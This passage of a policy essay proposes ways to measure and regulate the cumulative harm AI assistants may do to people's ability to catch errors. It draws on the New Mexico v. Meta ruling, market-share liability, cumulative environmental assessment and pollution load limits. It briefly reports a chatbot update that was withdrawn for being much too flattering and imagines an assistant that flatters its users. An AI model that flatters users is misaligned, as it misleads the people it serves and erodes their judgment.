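Even with a large sample, the result can move by more than 1.5 points with no change in anyone's skill if one year's paragraph is slightly easier than the last. Researchers would therefore have to reuse some paragraphs and keep them secret. They would also have to watch people take the test, since anyone taking it at home could ask an AI assistant. A second version that allows any tools would show whether aided scores were rising over the same period.

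Testing a new sample of people each year would reveal a decline but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers need a cohort, a group of people they test repeatedly. Suppose they had tested 20,000 adults before the assistants arrived and had kept testing them. If future users and non-users had both missed the error 40% of the time at the start, and users had then risen to 50% while non-users stayed at 40%, researchers would have good reason to suspect AI. If future users had already missed it 45% of the time at the start, half of today's 10-point gap would predate the assistants.

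A cohort also needs fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between a person's results in two successive years is 0.5, the sample can be half as large. But people drop out, those who stay get practice at the test, and cohorts still aren't experiments. Someone who takes a dull new job may start using an assistant and stop checking things in the same month, and the job may have caused both.

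Researchers also need the companies' usage logs, because people are poor judges of how much they use AI and for what. What companies choose to publish is no substitute, as New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta showed. Meta publishes reports on how common violations of its content rules are. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these measure "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems", which is different from how often users run into them (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). A count of the conversations that an AI company's own filters had flagged would have the same weakness.

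Companies may also withhold evidence of harm. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how, around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of the chemicals now called PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay warns that findings inside AI companies could similarly stay hidden for years.

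The New Mexico court ordered Meta to keep its data tools open to qualified researchers and transferred the choice of researchers from Meta to university research oversight boards. The same arrangement would suit AI, but conversations with an assistant are often more private than anything on Instagram. Researchers would rarely need to read them. They could answer most of the questions here using hours of use and types of task, linked to test scores with each person's consent.

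### When there is nobody left to compare

All of this will be harder later. The invented country still has 20 million non-users, but suppose that in ten years only 2% of adults don't use an assistant. Those people will be unusual, perhaps very old or opposed to AI on principle, so researchers will learn little from their scores about how everyone else would have done without an assistant. AI will also influence them indirectly, because they will read text that assistants wrote and work with people who use assistants.

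Social media research already has this problem. A 2023 advisory by the US Surgeon General, which the New Mexico court cited, reported that up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use social media. With so few non-users, the court relied partly on a comparison of heavier and lighter users, which found that high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. But such a comparison misses any harm that the two groups share. If most of the damage comes from the first half hour a day, heavy and light users will look nearly the same, and a researcher may conclude that the product is harmless.

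If every adult in the invented country used an assistant and half of them missed the error, 5 million more people would miss it than under the old 40% rate. The old test results would be almost the only evidence of the change. A country that is unsure whether AI harms judgment therefore has good reason to run the tests now, even if it waits to decide how to respond, because it can't collect today's results later.

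Some methods would still work after everyone had adopted AI. Researchers could pay randomly chosen users to stop using it for three months, or compare schools that introduced an assistant in different years. Paying users to stop would show whether an experienced bookkeeper's skill comes back. It would show much less about someone who never learned to check figures, because that person has no old skill to recover.

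### From a gap to a number of cases

With a trustworthy comparison of users and non-users, researchers can estimate how many cases are due to AI use. Epidemiologists make this kind of estimate with the attributable fraction, the share of all cases in a population that would not exist without the exposure.

Let p be the share of people who use AI, let r be the risk of missing the error among non-users, and let RR, the risk ratio, be the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk. The rate in the whole population is the weighted average of the two groups:

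(1 − p) × r + p × RR × r = r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If nobody used AI, and the two groups were alike in every other way, the rate would simply be r. The excess is what remains after subtracting r, which is r × p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the total rate makes r cancel out:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

In the invented country, p is 0.60 and RR is 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25. So p(RR − 1) is 0.15, and the fraction is 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. Thirteen percent of 23 million is 3 million, the same number that came from comparing today's results with those of four years ago.

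The result depends heavily on RR. Suppose that people who took up assistants were weaker at checking to begin with, and that about 45.5% of them would miss the error today even if AI did not exist. The true RR is then 50 / 45.5, or 1.10. The fraction drops to 0.06 / 1.06, or 5.7%, and the number of cases drops to 1.3 million, less than half the earlier estimate, even though no test score has changed. (A version of the formula for groups that differ from the start gives 5.9%.)

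The old test results provide a check on this explanation. If it is right, about 43% of the country would miss the error today without AI, up from 40% four years ago. Something other than AI must then have made people worse at checking, and anyone who defends the explanation should suggest what it was.

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. A user who is out of practice from relying on AI and also short of sleep might miss an error they would have caught if either had not been true. That miss is attributable to both AI and lack of sleep. A company therefore cannot show that AI is responsible for at most 10% of missed errors by showing that tiredness accounts for 90%.

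### The calculation in court

New Mexico tested this method in court in May 2026, in its lawsuit against Meta over harm to children from Instagram and Facebook. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, and Meta said it would appeal, according to Education Week (2026).

Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science and health science, was a witness for the state. He analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature, giving priority to strong study designs. He estimated how many problems would not have existed without social media.

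| Problem | Young people in New Mexico | Share of cases attributed to social media |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mental health concern | Ages 11 to 17 | 21% |
| Symptoms of depression | Youth | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | Middle and high school | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | Middle and high school | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | Middle and high school | 22% |
| Disordered eating | Middle school | 40% |

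Ward also testified that one in ten of all children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Together with the 21%, this implies that about half of the age group had at least one mental health concern.

The two figures do not show who is being harmed. A fraction of 21% can result from an exposure that reaches 95% of children and raises their risk by 28%, or from heavy use by a third of children that raises their risk by 80%. A rule for heavy users would do little in the first case but might be enough in the second.

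Salvatore (2026), in *Social Media Harm To Teens Can Be Pinpointed, Judge Told*, summarized a health computational scientist's testimony for the state as claiming that social media's share of the blame can be isolated and quantified. Meta's experts denied this. Justin McCrary, an economist who teaches at Columbia Law School, said Ward's findings were correlations and did not establish causes, according to Dinzeo and Swift (2026), in *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*. Three others, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies have not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems.

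Judge Biedscheid sided with Ward, finding McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and the other three experts' approach too restrictive because it left out much of the relevant evidence. The judge also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. That is a weak criticism, since treating patients does not help anyone decide whether a survey can prove causation.

McCrary's objection to the survey evidence is a good one. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, or a difficult home could cause both, and Ward could adjust only for what the survey had asked about. But Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, testified that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments who cut back became less lonely and depressed. Her testimony makes it more likely that some of the 21% is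 a real effect. It does not show that the figure is 21% rather than 10%, and the example of the invented country shows how easily such a figure can halve.

Another of Meta's criticisms is weaker against this kind of calculation. Salvatore (2026), in *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told*, reported that a statistics expert for the company faulted the state's key witness for ignoring other explanations, such as wider access to mental health care. Wider access could explain why more teenagers have a diagnosis than ten years ago, but it is less able to explain why the students who use social media most also report the most symptoms in a single year's survey.

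The ruling may not depend on Ward's percentages. Biedscheid wrote that even without them, more anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation among teenagers would be a "highly probable result" of how Meta designs its platforms for engagement. An appeals court could therefore reject the 21% and uphold the rest of the ruling. The 21% also covers social media as a whole, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, so Meta's share would have to be determined separately.

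### Dividing the total among the companies

Courts usually begin with the but-for test. When the evidence is statistical, some American courts require a claimant to show that the exposure more than doubled the risk, because only then is it more likely than not to have caused the harm. In the invented country, the RR is 1.25, so the chance that the exposure caused a particular user's harm is only one in five (0.25 / 1.25), and no user could win under this rule. A state that sues on behalf of the whole population has an easier task, because it does not have to identify which 3 million people were affected.

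The but-for test also goes wrong when there are several companies. If the largest provider in the invented country had never existed, most of its customers would probably have used one of the other two assistants and missed just as many errors. Each of the three companies could therefore argue that it made no difference, and each might be right, even though together they caused 3 million people to miss an error.

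The substantial-factor test, which the Los Angeles jury applied to Meta and Google, avoids this result because it requires only a real contribution. Biedscheid took a similar view and cited a California decision about lead paint in which the judges wrote that "[p]roportionality is not a causation issue". Under this approach, a company with a 20% share can be as liable as one with 50%. A court can use the test to determine who is responsible, but it still has to decide how much each company pays.

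The best-known method for dividing damages among defendants comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumors as an adult. As many as 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court held that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

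AI users have almost the opposite problem from Sindell, who could argue that DES had caused her illness but could not identify the manufacturer. An AI user knows which assistant they used, and the company has the logs, but neither can tell whether the assistant caused the harm. Market-share liability helps plaintiffs who cannot show which company made the product that injured them, but it does not help them show that the product caused the injury.

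Market share is more useful once a court or legislature has settled on a total. *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state's experts put the cost of repairing the harm to young people at about $3.7 billion over 15 years, and that the state asked for $953 million, or about 26%, as Meta's "equitable share". Biedscheid ordered less, partly because of "Meta's market share", even though Meta had not proposed its own way of dividing the cost. The ruling does not give a percentage for that share, so it offers the next court little guidance.

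Splitting the invented country's 3 million cases by each provider's share of use assumes that an hour with any of the assistants does the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that the smallest provider's assistant flatters its users and gives them finished answers, and does three times as much harm per hour as either of the other two.

| Provider | Share of use | Cases if every hour is equally harmful | Cases if the smallest provider's hours are three times as harmful |
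|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 1.5 million | 1.07 million |
| Middle | 30% | 900,000 | 640,000 |
| Smallest | 20% | 600,000 | 1.29 million |

The smallest company now has the largest share of the harm. Dividing the bill by use would charge it for less than half of the harm it caused and make its more careful competitors pay for the rest. It would also give all three companies a weak incentive to improve, because a company that made its assistant safer would save only a fraction of the resulting reduction in the total bill.

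The New Mexico evidence suggests that such differences are real. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Yet the educators who testified named Instagram as their largest source of trouble. Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from the court's order because it does not recommend content or strangers to teenagers. A company's share can therefore depend on which harm a court counts and which of the company's products the court considers.

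Dividing responsibility by use also assumes that harm rises linearly with exposure. Suppose harm begins only after an hour a day. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day with each of two assistants has passed that point, though neither assistant alone would have taken them past it. Removing either assistant would end the harm, provided the user did not replace it. Each company is then a but-for cause of all the harm, and because no calculation can reveal their true shares, someone has to choose a rule for dividing it.

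*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concludes from the history of radiation regulation that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". Regulators have long presumed that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer, and they have argued about this assumption for decades. A 2025 executive order cited no new evidence when it told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the assumption and adopt fixed limits instead.

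A sensible default for AI would borrow from *Sindell*. A court or regulator could divide liability by each company's share of use, then let any company reduce its portion by proving that its assistant does less harm per hour. Proving this would require test scores linked to usage logs, which the companies are best placed to help researchers collect. A company with a safer product would therefore have a reason to open its records. But the provider whose assistant does the most harm would prefer to pay the default share, so regulators would also need the power to demand its data.

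## Cumulative environmental impact assessment

Courts divide the cost of a harm after it occurs, but environmental law also provides for assessing projects beforehand. In an ordinary impact assessment, officials study what a proposed mine, road or dam would do to its surroundings. In a cumulative assessment, they add the project's effects to those of everything else that affects the same river, forest or species, and judge the total. Smuha proposes that the EU require assessments on this model before anyone deploys an AI system that could damage society's interests.

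### From application to follow-up

A hypothetical new logging road in northeastern British Columbia would cross the range of the Chinchaga caribou, a real herd. The figures for the herd come from the Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021).

An assessment needs a trigger, usually a permit application. Assessors then choose what to protect, in this case the herd, and set boundaries in space and time. Nelson reports that practitioners recommend matching the area to whatever suffers the effects, which here means the herd's whole range, not just the land beside the road. This choice can decide the outcome. In an earlier case about a winter road, Alberta's lawyers told Canada's Supreme Court that the road would take up only 23 of the 840,000 square kilometers under a treaty. Justice Ian Binnie answered that losing 23 square kilometers is serious if they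 include your hunting ground.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Scientists estimated that the herd had 483 caribou in 2004 and 250 in 2010, and a 2016 survey found at least 194. An assessor who uses 2016 as the baseline will treat a badly reduced herd as normal.

The assessment then covers the effects of other people's activities, both past and foreseeable. Studies have found that people have disturbed 74% to 79% of the herd's habitat through logging, roads, oil and gas wells, and strips cleared to survey for oil. The effects also extend well beyond the cleared land, because caribou may keep as far as 5.5 kilometers away from a logged area.

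Assessors then judge whether the effect is significant. Suppose the road would disturb another 0.1% of the range. Canada's environment ministry uses a threshold of 35% disturbed habitat, and the range is already at more than twice that level, so an assessor who compares the total with the threshold would have good reason to call the road significant. If the assessor instead compares the road with the existing damage, its effect looks trivial, and each new project looks smaller as the range gets worse. The threshold itself depends on a judgment about acceptable risk, since the ministry expects a herd at 35% disturbance to have a 60% chance of sustaining itself.

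The last steps are mitigation, decision and follow-up. The logging company might offer to replant old survey strips or close the road after the harvest. Officials then approve the road, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Afterward, someone should check whether the herd fared as the assessors predicted.

### The American definition and its removal

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment. Its list of what a statement must contain does not mention cumulative effects. The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the White House, defined cumulative impact in regulations it issued in 1978 as an action's impact "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever takes those other actions. Under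 the regulations, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time. This phrase also describes well the 14,600 conversations that a typical user in the invented country has had with an assistant.

The first Trump administration repealed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Carter's 1977 order directing the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding NEPA regulations. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed all of its NEPA regulations that April. The final version, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), concluded that without Carter's order the Council has no power to bind other agencies. The Council had received about 108,000 comments,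 some 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing in response.

The courts had also narrowed the duty. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railroads had held six public meetings and written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The board noted that the railroad could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board had not fully analyzed either effect.

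The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that NEPA requires agencies to study the project under review but not separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and especially not projects they have no power to regulate. Kavanaugh wrote that in such cases "the causal chain is too attenuated", as quoted by Good Morning America. Courts must also defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to cover. Three other justices agreed only with the result.

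Under the decision, a project's own effects still count if they appear far away or years later, and an agency may also examine neighboring projects, though little now requires it to. In September 2025 the Council told agencies, in nonbinding guidance, that NEPA does not require them to analyze other projects separate in time or place, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. The law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main framework now. A cumulative assessment in the United States therefore depends largely on which agency is in charge and how much it chooses to examine.

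NEPA would not cover AI's effects on human judgment anyway. In 1983 the Supreme Court considered whether regulators had to study the psychological harm that people near Three Mile Island might suffer if a nuclear reactor there restarted. The Court said no, because NEPA covers health effects only if they are closely connected to a change in the physical environment. Congress could borrow NEPA's procedure for AI, but it would have to pass a new law.

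### The European "in combination" test

EU law requires an assessment of projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects, and it sets a much stricter rule for protected habitats. Under the Habitats Directive of 1992, authorities must assess any plan or project that is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, either alone or "in combination with other plans or projects". They may approve it only after making sure that it will not harm the site's integrity. There is an exception for projects that have no alternative and serve an overriding public interest, but the government must compensate for the damage to nature.

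Under NEPA, an agency can approve a project even after finding that it will do serious harm, whereas under the EU's Habitats Directive, uncertainty about harm can be enough to block a project. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the European Court of Justice held that a project can be approved only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains about the absence of harm. The fishing had gone on for years under licenses that the government renewed annually. The court treated each renewal as a new project, so an activity already under way still had to be assessed.

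The drawback of this strictness became clear in the Netherlands. The Dutch government had permitted new sources of nitrogen pollution near protected sites, counting on later reductions. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that these reductions were not certain enough, and thousands of farming and building projects stalled, including many that would each have added very little nitrogen. A test that accounts for accumulated harm will sometimes block nearly harmless activities because the sites cannot absorb any more pollution.

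### A breach with no decisive project

Canada's federal law also requires assessors to consider a project's effects together with those of other activities, but the most important Canadian ruling on cumulative effects came from a treaty dispute.

The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, in northeastern British Columbia, joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, fish and trap, and the government's negotiators promised that they would be as free to do so as if they had never signed it. It also allows the government to "take up" land for settlement, mining, logging and other purposes, and over the following century the government took up a great deal. Blueberry sued the province, arguing that the combined effects of development, rather than any single well, road or logged area, had broken the treaty. *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard*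 (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) identifies the case as the first in which a court held that the cumulative effects of many projects can infringe a treaty.

Justice Burke first decided that the province infringed the treaty if development had diminished the rights to hunt, fish or trap in a significant or meaningful way. The province had argued that it infringed the treaty only if no meaningful right remained. Burke called this reading "illogical and, ultimately, dishonourable", since a court that waited until the right was gone could do little to restore it. But she did not count every interference as an infringement, because the treaty plainly allowed some development.

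The evidence of loss was strong. In 2016, 73% of the territory at issue lay within 250 meters of an industrial disturbance, and by 2018 the figure was 85%. Less than 14% of it was intact forest. One witness had returned to his family's trapline and found it almost entirely clearcut. The province answered with long lists of places where Blueberry's members still hunted, fished and camped, and argued that they could also use land farther away. Burke was unpersuaded. People who have to travel much farther to find a moose may still find one, and their persistence showed how much the right mattered to them. (An AI company could produce a similar list in the invented country, where 27 million adults still catch the error.)

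The province blamed wolves for the decline of the caribou. One of Blueberry's experts agreed that wolves were the immediate cause, but traced the problem to development. Roads and survey strips give wolves easy access to caribou, and the young growth on cleared land attracts moose and deer, which feed more wolves. Burke needed to find only that the province's actions had, more likely than not, caused or contributed to the infringement. She also noted that the province held much of the relevant data, and that a judge may draw an inference against a defendant who presents too little evidence. AI companies, which hold the usage logs, would be in much the same position.

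The province had its own policy for assessing cumulative effects, approved in 2016. This part of the ruling should worry anyone who hopes to copy such a policy. Officials chose to assess forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. By the summer of 2020 they had finished only the grizzly bear assessment, and the official who set a local logging limit found the result hard to apply. When a lawyer asked the manager responsible whether the policy had set any thresholds for acceptable change by 2014, she replied, "No, it never does." Burke concluded that it was "largely business as usual".

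She declared that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative impacts of development, and that it could not keep authorizing activities that unjustifiably infringed Blueberry's rights. She suspended the second declaration for six months and told both sides to negotiate an enforceable way to assess and manage cumulative impacts. McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights* notes that existing approvals stayed in force. The province did not appeal.

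*Yahey* shows that a court can find a breach from cumulative effects alone. However, Blueberry had two advantages that AI users in the invented country lack. Canada's constitution protects Blueberry's treaty rights, while no one in the invented country has a constitutional right to keep their skill at checking figures. Blueberry could also sue a single defendant that had authorized nearly all of the damage. AI assistants are released in the invented country without government approval, so a court would have no official's approvals to consider together.

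### Assessing a new version of an assistant

Suppose the invented country passes a law requiring a cumulative assessment before any major AI release. The largest provider applies to release a new version of its assistant that is more convenient than the old one. The company expects its users to use the assistant 10% more.

| Step | What the assessor can fill in | What the assessor cannot fill in |
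|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company's application | Which smaller updates should also count |
| Thing to protect | The ability to catch a planted error without help | Decisional capacity, which the test does not cover |
| Boundaries | All adults, from four years ago to four years from now | Effects on children who are still learning to check |
| Baseline | 40% missed the error before AI | Today's rate if AI had never arrived |
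| Contributions of others | The rivals' shares of use, 30% and 20% | Harm per hour from each assistant, and the rivals' next releases |
| Effect of the release | Between zero and 150,000 more adults who miss the error | The likeliest figure in that range |
| Significance | A rate of 46% now and up to 46.3% later | The highest acceptable rate |
| Mitigation | Hints before full answers | How much harm the hints would prevent |
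| Decision | The options: approve, refuse or attach conditions | How to weigh lost skill against saved time |
| Follow-up | A yearly test of the whole population | The part of any change due to this release |

The upper estimate is 150,000 cases, or 10% of the largest provider's 1.5 million, and assumes that people keep up the heavier use for long enough. If the true risk ratio is 1.10 rather than 1.25, the estimate falls to about 65,000. If users offset the heavier use by spending less time with the two rival assistants, it could be zero.

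The worst problem is that impact assessments compare a project with what would happen without it. If the government refuses the new version, people will keep using the old one, and perhaps keep losing their skills. The assessor can therefore attribute only the difference between the two versions to the release. The existing 3 million cases, and any further cases the old version would have caused, count as background. If the new version were just like the old one and led to no extra use, its measured effect would be zero even while the national failure rate kept rising.

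### Why release-by-release assessment fails

Unlike a railroad, which is built once, an AI assistant can change every week. Its developer can retrain the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or add a feature, and a small update may matter more than a new numbered version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot much too flattering, although the underlying model was still called GPT-4o. The Utah railroad's assessment took about ten months just to get from draft to final version. An assessment of an AI assistant that took that long would describe a version that nobody used anymore. It may also never begin unless a law requires it, as EU law does by making some large platforms and AI developers assess their risks to society.

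Frequent updates also make each update look harmless. Suppose the largest provider changed its assistant every week for the past four years, and each of the 208 changes contributed equally to its 1.5 million cases. Each change would have added about 7,200 cases, or 0.014 percentage points. By the formula used earlier to plan a yearly survey, detecting one such change would require about 180 million people per wave. The country has only 50 million adults, so a careful and honest assessor could find all 208 changes insignificant.

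Ireland once had a similar problem with its bogs. It required environmental assessments only for projects above a certain size, and many peat-digging projects stayed below that size. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in 1999 because a limit based on size alone ignored the projects' cumulative effect.

Lowering the limit would not help much without an agreed threshold for the total. With caribou, everyone can see that extinction is the outcome to avoid, but a country still functions when 46% of adults miss an error, and presumably would at 50%. Smuha accepts that society's more abstract interests are harder to measure than air pollution and suggests breaking them into concrete parts, as existing indexes do for the rule of law. The planted-error test measures one such part, but it cannot determine what the threshold should be.

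Even a perfect assessment might not change an agency's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and an agency that has accurately described a project's damage is free to approve it. NEPA's defenders can reply that publicity has some influence, since officials may not want to approve a project with a bad forecast. Lawsuits added more pressure. The railroad in the Supreme Court case won approval in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Court ruled in 2025. But that pressure came largely from delay, which also holds up good projects, and the Court has now weakened it, so a flawed impact statement no longer necessarily cancels an approval.

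### Assessing the whole sector

The most promising fix is to replace release-by-release assessment with a study of all three assistants together, which a regulator could carry out on a fixed schedule, whether or not there had been a new release. There are precedents for this. The US Supreme Court said in 1976 that an agency must consider related coal proposals together if they are before it at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. Canadian law allows the government to assess a whole region, including activities that already exist there.

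This would solve several problems in the invented country. The assessor would examine the full six-point rise, which a survey of about 1,050 people per wave can detect, and would not have to work out what any one update did. A company also could not escape review by splitting a big change into small ones. But the reviews would have to be fairly frequent. Since 2023, US agencies have generally been able to rely on a broad review of this kind for five years after completing it, which is longer than the assistants in the invented country have existed.

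Approvals that expire would deal with the problem of the old version. If every large assistant needed a new license each year, as the Dutch cockle boats did, the assessor would have to compare renewal with refusal, and the harm from ordinary continued use would count. But this would give the government a yearly veto over a product that 30 million people use to write and look things up. It would also be a heavy burden for a new company competing with the three incumbents. A lighter version would require a full assessment only if the yearly test showed a decline of, say, two points.

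Prior approval can also delay improvements. A company that had made its assistant less flattering would have to keep offering the more flattering version until regulators approved the change. Regulators could exempt changes that reduce harm, but companies would then have an incentive to describe any change that way.

Smuha would also give everyone the right to comment on an assessment and to challenge in court a public decision made without a proper one. Challengers would not have to prove that the decision harmed them personally. These rights would help the users in the invented country, but Smuha's main example is a public authority that wants to use AI in its own decisions. When a private company releases an AI system, there is no public decision to challenge unless the law requires the government to approve the release first.

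British Columbia's experience suggests that a sector-wide study is not enough either. The province had a province-wide policy covering all kinds of development, but it kept issuing permits because no finding could require it to stop. After the ruling, the two sides negotiated an agreement, signed in January 2023, that limits the disturbance from new oil and gas development to 750 hectares of Blueberry's territory a year.

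## Limits and charges on total exposure

British Columbia's 750-hectare limit sets the total in advance, as Feinberg proposed for pollution, so officials no longer have to argue about whether the next well is significant on its own. US states have drawn up nearly 50,000 similar budgets for polluted water, which have worked much better at controlling pollution from factories than from farms.

### A pollution budget for a river

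Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, each state decides what its waters are for, such as drinking, swimming or fishing, and sets quality standards to match. If a river falls short, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a given pollutant that can enter the river without breaking the standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then approves or rejects the result. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula:

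allowed load = allocations to point sources + allocations to diffuse sources + margin of safety

Point sources, such as factories and sewage plants, release pollution from an identifiable place, usually a pipe. Diffuse sources include fertilizer that washes off fields and natural background pollution. The margin of safety is a reserve that must cover "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect the water, according to the Act, as quoted in a court opinion published by Justia.

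Suppose a river can take 100 pounds of phosphorus a day but receives 150, of which 70 come from a sewage plant and 80 from farms. The state holds back 10 pounds as a safety margin, then allocates 40 to the plant and 50 to the farms. Each side has to cut 30 pounds. If the plant makes its cut and the farms do nothing, the river still receives 120 pounds a day.

This is a danger because the two allocations have very different legal force. The plant's 40 pounds become a binding limit in its permit, but the farms' 50 may be little more than a guess. The federal rule, which Lexaris reproduces, accepts anything from fairly accurate estimates to "gross allotments" for the farms' share. The EPA also has no direct power to make landowners reduce runoff, so it relies mostly on grants and voluntary programs.

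The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked state officials about a representative sample of 191 TMDLs, all more than five years old. According to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013), 83% had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had met those for diffuse sources. The EPA had estimated that restoring all the waters damaged by diffuse pollution would take more than 1,000 years at past rates of funding and repair. GAO suggested that Congress reconsider the voluntary approach, but Congress took no action.

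That survey is old and relies on officials' own reports, but recent results from Chesapeake Bay look similar. Six states and Washington, D.C., had until 2025 to cut the pollution flowing into the bay. They met their sediment goal and 90% of their phosphorus goal, but only 57% of their nitrogen goal, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*. Upgrades to wastewater plants account for 64% of the nitrogen reduction since 2009, although the largest reductions since 2020 have come from diffuse sources. The bay's leaders have now missed all three of their nutrient deadlines, according to SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026).

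*The nonpoint source challenge* (Easton, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the shortfall to diffuse sources. Officials may have overestimated how well measures on farms work, and changing farmers' behavior through voluntary programs is hard. Old nutrients also keep reaching the Chesapeake Bay for years after farmers change their practices. Even so, the revised agreement again relies on voluntary measures and extends the cleanup to 2040, according to Inside Climate News' *After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline*.

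Enforcement is the weak point here, more than the formula. If so, the invented country should be a good candidate for a load limit, because it has three companies to regulate rather than thousands of farms.

### Charges and tradable permits

A regulator can also impose a pollution charge. A company then pays for every ton it releases, so it has a reason to cut any pollution that costs less to cut than to pay for. The regulator sets the price but does not control the total amount released. As Nelson (2025) points out in *Regulatory Intervention*, a company can pay and carry on as before.

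With tradable permits, the regulator instead fixes the total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets trading determine the price. Suppose two power plants must each cut one ton of pollution, which costs $100 a ton at the first plant and $500 at the second. If the first plant cuts two tons and sells its spare permit to the second for $300, each plant is $200 better off, and total pollution is the same. The United States has used permits like these since 1995 to reduce the sulfur dioxide that causes acid rain.

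Trading is safe only if a ton of pollution from one plant does about as much damage as a ton from another. Nelson raises the same problem with offsets, which let a company make up for harm in one place by doing good in another. Offsets work only if the harm and the good are interchangeable, and often they are not.

### AI as a contaminant

In *The silent accumulation* (2026), Vladimír Šucha of the European University Institute applies this kind of thinking to AI. He proposes that governments treat everyday AI systems as contaminants of the mental environment. Recommendation feeds, predictive text and AI assistants seldom worry regulators, who assess each system separately. He compares these systems to traces of heavy metals in drinking water, which regulators once accepted because each exposure seemed small.

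Šucha measures exposure along five dimensions:

- frequency, or how often a person deals with AI systems
- duration, both of each session and over a lifetime
- intensity, or how actively a system shapes what the person sees and thinks
- diversity, or how many different systems the person uses
- developmental timing, or the stage of life at which the exposure happens

The harm could then come through weaker attention, emotional dependency, changes in social connection, dependence on AI for decisions, or a fragmented sense of identity. Šucha considers the evidence on decisions the strongest, and cites studies that link the use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. The evidence on attention consists mostly of small correlations, many from research on phones and media rather than AI.

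Šucha names results that would count against each pathway. For example, the claim about decisions would look weaker if people who delegate heavily in one area of life still decided as well as before in the others. But the framework is theoretical and has no dose-response data, which would show how much harm follows from a given amount of exposure. Šucha acknowledges that the necessary metrics and thresholds do not exist yet, and that people use AI consciously but do not choose how they absorb lead.

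### A load limit for the invented country

Suppose the invented country's legislature allows the failure rate to rise 4 percentage points above the old rate of 40%, and reserves 1 point as a safety margin. The three assistants account for all AI use, so the diffuse term can be zero for now. That leaves 3 points to allocate.

The actual rise in the failure rate is 6 points. If this is divided by share of use, the three providers contribute 3.0, 1.8 and 1.2 points. The simplest solution is for each to halve its contribution, to 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 points. The failure rate would then fall from 46% to 43%, and 1.5 million more adults would catch the planted error.

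Halving is only one option. EPA's *Allocations* refers to a list of 19 ways to divide a load among point sources and recommends considering cost, fairness, each source's relative contribution, small companies' ability to pay, and any cuts a source has already made.

| Provider | Points today | Everyone halves | Equal allocations | Smallest provider exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
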